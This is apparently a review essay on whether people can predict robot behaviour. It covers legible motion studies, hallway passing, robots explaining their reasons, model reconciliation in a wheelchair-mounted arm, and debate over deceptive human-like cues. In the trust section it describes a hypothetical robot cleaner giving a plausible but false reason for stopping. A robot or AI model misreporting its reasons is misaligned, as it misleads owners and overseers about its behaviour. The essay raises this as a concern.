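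It is less clear how people reached the right answer. They knew which object they wanted, so when the robot had guessed correctly, anyone who felt that it was cooperating could name its goal without looking closely at its path. Cases in which the robot is confident but wrong would help show whether people relied on its path or on the feeling that it was cooperating. Liu and colleagues say they didn't directly evaluate such cases, and warn that assertive help towards the wrong object might be harder for a user to ignore.

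Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Exaggerated movement reduced their steering effort by 27 percent and raised their ratings for intuitiveness and collaboration by more than half. The average reach took longer, though, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The researchers didn't stop the arm mid-movement to ask people about its goal, because doing so could have been dangerous. The drop in steering suggests that people were more willing to leave the task to the robot, but this is good only if they also take back control when it heads for the wrong target.

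In the screen study, some people found the strongest exaggeration too assertive and preferred the medium setting. Designers may therefore want to adjust how legible a robot is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents software that varies a robot's motion smoothly from ambiguous to very clear. So far its developers have tested it only on simulated reaching tasks, without human observers.

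### Passing a robot in a hallway

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a hallway can usually see that it is heading for the other end, but she also needs to know which side it will pass on. Goyal and colleagues tested whether legible motion helps more when it conveys the robot's next move rather than its destination. They had 45 people walk up and down a hallway 2 metres wide, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a slow wheeled robot came the other way.

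The robot used five methods in turn. With one, it made its destination clear, and with another, it only avoided collisions. With the other three, it signalled which side it would pass on by moving towards that side early. In one of these three, it chose the side at random and kept to it, while in the other two it adapted to the person's movements.

The table shows when the speeds and directions of the person and the robot first made it clear that they would pass at a comfortable distance, measured as time before their closest point. It also shows how much of the avoiding the robot did and how competent people thought it was.

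| What the robot signalled | Safe passing clear this long beforehand | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side that the encounter was already tending towards | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |

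People and robots approached each other at about 1.4 metres a second, so an extra second gave them nearly 1.5 metres more room to adjust. Signalling the destination did not help, because the efficient path to one end of a hallway is already the most legible path to it. Participants complained that the robot took the path they were on. They needed to know the robot's next action, and an observer can be right about a robot's goal without knowing that.

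Goyal and colleagues took the longer times to mean that people had worked out the robot's intention earlier. But when a robot moves aside early, it becomes clear sooner that the two will pass safely, even if the person hasn't noticed the move. The robot that picked a side at random helps a little with this problem, because it couldn't have done well just by choosing the side people prefer. People and robots passed on the usual side in 69 percent of encounters overall, but in only 51 percent with that robot. But that robot still moved out of the middle of the hallway, so the study can't fully separate the effect of understanding the robot from the effect of having more space.

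Participants also rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the five methods. This may be because the statement was about the robot's destination, and everyone could tell that it was going to the other end. Asking participants which side the robot would take, while it was still three metres away, would have tested prediction better.

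In a second study, 45 other people did the same task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Their opinions of the robot hardly depended on how it moved. But it became clear earlier that they and the robot would pass safely with the two adaptive methods (2.35 and 1.78 seconds beforehand) than with plain collision avoidance (0.81 seconds). People also changed speed less abruptly beside the better of the two. So a robot's motion can make an encounter smoother without improving people's opinion of the robot, perhaps because they respond to the motion without consciously working out what the robot intends.

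### Robots that give reasons

A robot that can talk could tell people why it is doing something. Thellman and de Graaf describe a proposal that robots should explain their intentional actions as people do, by citing beliefs and desires. A robot cleaner might say, "I'm going to the kitchen because I want to recharge and I think my station is there." People prefer such explanations to an account of the algorithm.

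To explain its actions well, a robot would have to tell its intentional actions from its accidents, because people expect reasons for the first and causes for the second. If it accidentally knocks over a vase, it should say "my wheel slipped" rather than "I wanted to reach the kitchen." It would also have to select one or two relevant reasons from everything it has computed. Someone who asks why the cleaner went to the kitchen may want to know why it didn't go to the hall, where she has just put the station. Finally, the robot would have to choose the right moment, since a badly timed explanation can lower people's opinion of it.

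A harder problem is that these words may not correspond to anything inside the robot. If the cleaner's stored map marks the station in the kitchen, "I think my station is there" fairly summarizes the map, and the owner can predict that the cleaner will go elsewhere once someone corrects the map.

Other robot cleaners may have no such map. Engineers can train a robot by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. The trained network may steer the robot left near the sofa when the battery is low, because that usually led to the station during training. The explanation "I think my station is in the kitchen" would fit tonight's journey equally well, but the network contains no such belief for the owner to correct. If she tells the robot that the station has moved, she will wrongly expect it to change course. Explaining a robot's behaviour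 by its beliefs therefore helps people predict what it will do only if the robot would act differently when the belief was different.

Thellman and de Graaf have a related concern about reinforcement learning, which they say most current work on explainable robots uses. They think it is suited to correcting people's mistakes about what a robot believes about a ball or a cup, but may not be able to correct mistakes about what it believes about other minds, such as the idea that the robot knows someone is trying to deceive it. They suggest models that learn from stored examples instead, because such a model can switch to a different way of reasoning when someone explains why its answer was wrong. The evidence for this comes from computer models of how five-year-olds learn to reason about beliefs, so using such models in robots is still speculative.

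In *Explanation through behavior*, Belkaid argues that robots should often explain themselves without words, through gaze, posture and gesture. A robot that recited every processing step would overwhelm its user with useless information. Belkaid says these nonverbal signals are informative only if they come from the robot's actual internal processes. In one design, repeated failure at a task puts the robot in a state of "frustration" that changes where it directs its attention and gaze. Someone who notices the change could correctly predict that the robot is about to try something else.

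Many experiments on robot gestures don't meet this standard, because a hidden operator or a fixed script produces the signals. These experiments show how people respond to well-chosen signals, but not that a robot could choose them itself. People also respond to signals that carry no information. Belkaid describes a strategy game in which the robot iCub looked at the players or away from them just before they chose a move. Its gaze was unrelated to its choice or to the right answer, but still affected how quickly the players responded.

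### Finding where two models differ

A user often needs to know which of her assumptions about a robot is wrong, rather than a general account of why it acts as it does. In model reconciliation, the robot compares its model of the situation with the user's and explains the difference. Earlier versions mostly explained why a plan was the best one, and assumed that the robot already knew what the user believed, although few users would be willing to describe all their beliefs to a robot.

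Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, avoid this by using the user's question to work out the difference. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair. When a user asks why it can't do something, a large language model picks out the object and the action in the question, then searches the robot's records for them. The search has five possible outcomes.

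| What the user wrongly assumes | Example of a question | What the robot explains |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows this kind of object | "Why can't you grasp the pineapple?" | It doesn't know what a pineapple is |
| The robot has detected this object here | "Why can't you grasp the purple mug?" | It hasn't located a purple mug |
| The robot can do this kind of action | "Why can't you cut the apple?" | Nobody has trained it to cut |
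| The robot can do this action now | "Why can't you pour into the green mug?" | It believes that it isn't holding the bottle |
| The robot can't do something that it can in fact do | "Why can't you grasp the apple?" | It can |

Sometimes the robot is mistaken. If it says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can answer that the drawer is closed, and the robot changes its record. If it has missed an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to give its camera a better view.

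Explanations of what a robot believes are a promising way to deal with the perceptual belief problem. The user learns about one particular belief when it matters, unlike the people who read a general description of a robot's senses in advance. An explanation can also help her predict the robot's behavior when the belief is false. If the robot says it thinks the drawer is open, she can predict that it won't pull the handle, even though she can see that the drawer is closed.

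Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The system correctly explained that an object was missing from the robot's records in 100 percent of runs. It correctly explained why an action wasn't currently possible in 78.8 percent, and gave a suitable suggestion for finding a missing object in 78.1 percent.

Some errors came from names. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual names raised the score for explaining why an action wasn't possible to 92.4 percent. That part of the test had only 11 situations, so these percentages are rough. The scores average two sets of judgements, one by a member of the research team and one by the same language model that wrote the answers. The two sets agreed closely.

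When the researchers gave the language model only the camera image and the user's question, without the robot's records, it did considerably worse on every test. Without them, a model can produce a sensible reason why a robot might fail to pour, but it can't determine which reason applies to this robot.

One weakness of the system is that when a user says the microwave is open, the robot accepts this and overwrites its record. If she is wrong, her belief and the robot's record are now both wrong. She might then correctly predict that the robot will try to reach inside, but she would not expect it to hit the door.

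No users took part in the scored tests, and Besch and colleagues say a user study should come next. The results show that a robot can often find the right explanation, but not whether hearing it helps a person better predict what the robot will do next.

### Better predictions or only more trust

*Explainable artificial agents* (Papagni, 2022) proposes that robots should explain their role and abilities at the start of each encounter and give further explanations when something unexpected happens. In an experiment in this dissertation that followed people's trust over several days, explanations helped to restore trust after a system had gone wrong. Restoring trust is useful if the system usually works well, but harmful if it is about to fail again in the same way, because people should then trust it less.

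Papagni also argues, drawing on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, that people making sense of events look for plausible stories more than accurate ones. Designers have to leave something out of any explanation, but a plausible story can restore trust without being true. For example, a robot cleaner that stopped because of a software fault might say it was being careful of the cat, and its owner would then expect it to stop for the cat tomorrow. The poor results of the language model without access to the robot's records are a good reason to put accuracy before plausibility.

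The evidence for legible motion is better, because Dragan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues asked people to name the robot's goal and checked their answers. Dragan also had people work with a robot on a physical task (*Legible Robot Motion Planning*, 2015), and the results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved their performance, trust and comfort. But these studies mostly show that people can identify the goal of a robot that is working properly, and the hallway study measured how people walked rather than what they expected.

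A change meant to make a robot easier to predict could raise ratings of trust or liking while making people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. For example, if a robot cleaner gives a reason for every turn in a friendly voice, its owners may become surer which room it will enter next without being right more often.

### Should robots invite attribution at all?

Some robot ethicists argue that human-like cues deceive people, even if nobody intends them to. They point out that an edible butterfly can deceive birds because it has evolved the markings of an inedible one. Some people with dementia come to believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their beds for it, although its makers designed it for children. On this view, a robot deceives people if its appearance or behaviour leads them to believe that it understands or cares about them.

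These critics object only to illusions that do harm, and accept that robot pets can comfort people and improve their well-being. People who think a robot cares about them may neglect human company, or tell the robot secrets that a business can exploit. People who overestimate what a robot understands may give it work it can't do safely, such as looking after a child. The robot might not be able to tell a child who picks up scissors for a craft project from one who is about to poke them into a toaster.

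Others reply that deception requires an intention to create a false belief, and that a robot seal can comfort someone who knows it isn't a seal. This is partly a disagreement about what "deception" means. A false belief about what a robot can do leads people to make the same mistakes in predicting its behavior, whether or not anyone intended the belief.

Papagni argues that attributing intentions to artificial agents is ethically acceptable as long as it is obvious that they are artificial, and that robots should use explanations to help people choose the best way to interpret them in each situation. For example, a robot vacuum might say "I'm looking for my station" while it is working normally but "my left wheel is blocked" when it gets stuck. Its owner would then know to stop interpreting its behavior in terms of intentions and check the wheel for tangled hair.

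The second part of this position is more useful for prediction than the first. Making it obvious that a robot is a machine keeps people from mistaking it for a person or an animal, and lets adults enjoy it as a character without being fooled. But it doesn't show people what the robot can sense or do. Everyone in the driving simulator knew they were in a car, and they still trusted it more when it had a name and a voice.

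Disclosure also works less well for young children and people with dementia, who may not understand or remember it. A reminder that a robot pet has no feelings could also spoil the comfort it gives.

A stricter condition would require each cue to match a real ability. A robot could have eyes if there were cameras behind them and it turned them towards whatever it was about to approach, because people could then use its gaze to predict its path. Eyes that move only to look friendly would not meet this condition, even if the packaging clearly labelled the product as a robot.

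The critics propose requiring makers of robots for sensitive uses, such as care, to prove that their products do no psychological harm, much as drug companies must provide evidence about a new medicine. Regulators could also require evidence about prediction. A company that wanted to put eyes on a care robot would then have to show that people predict its movements more accurately with the eyes than without them, including when its cameras have missed something.
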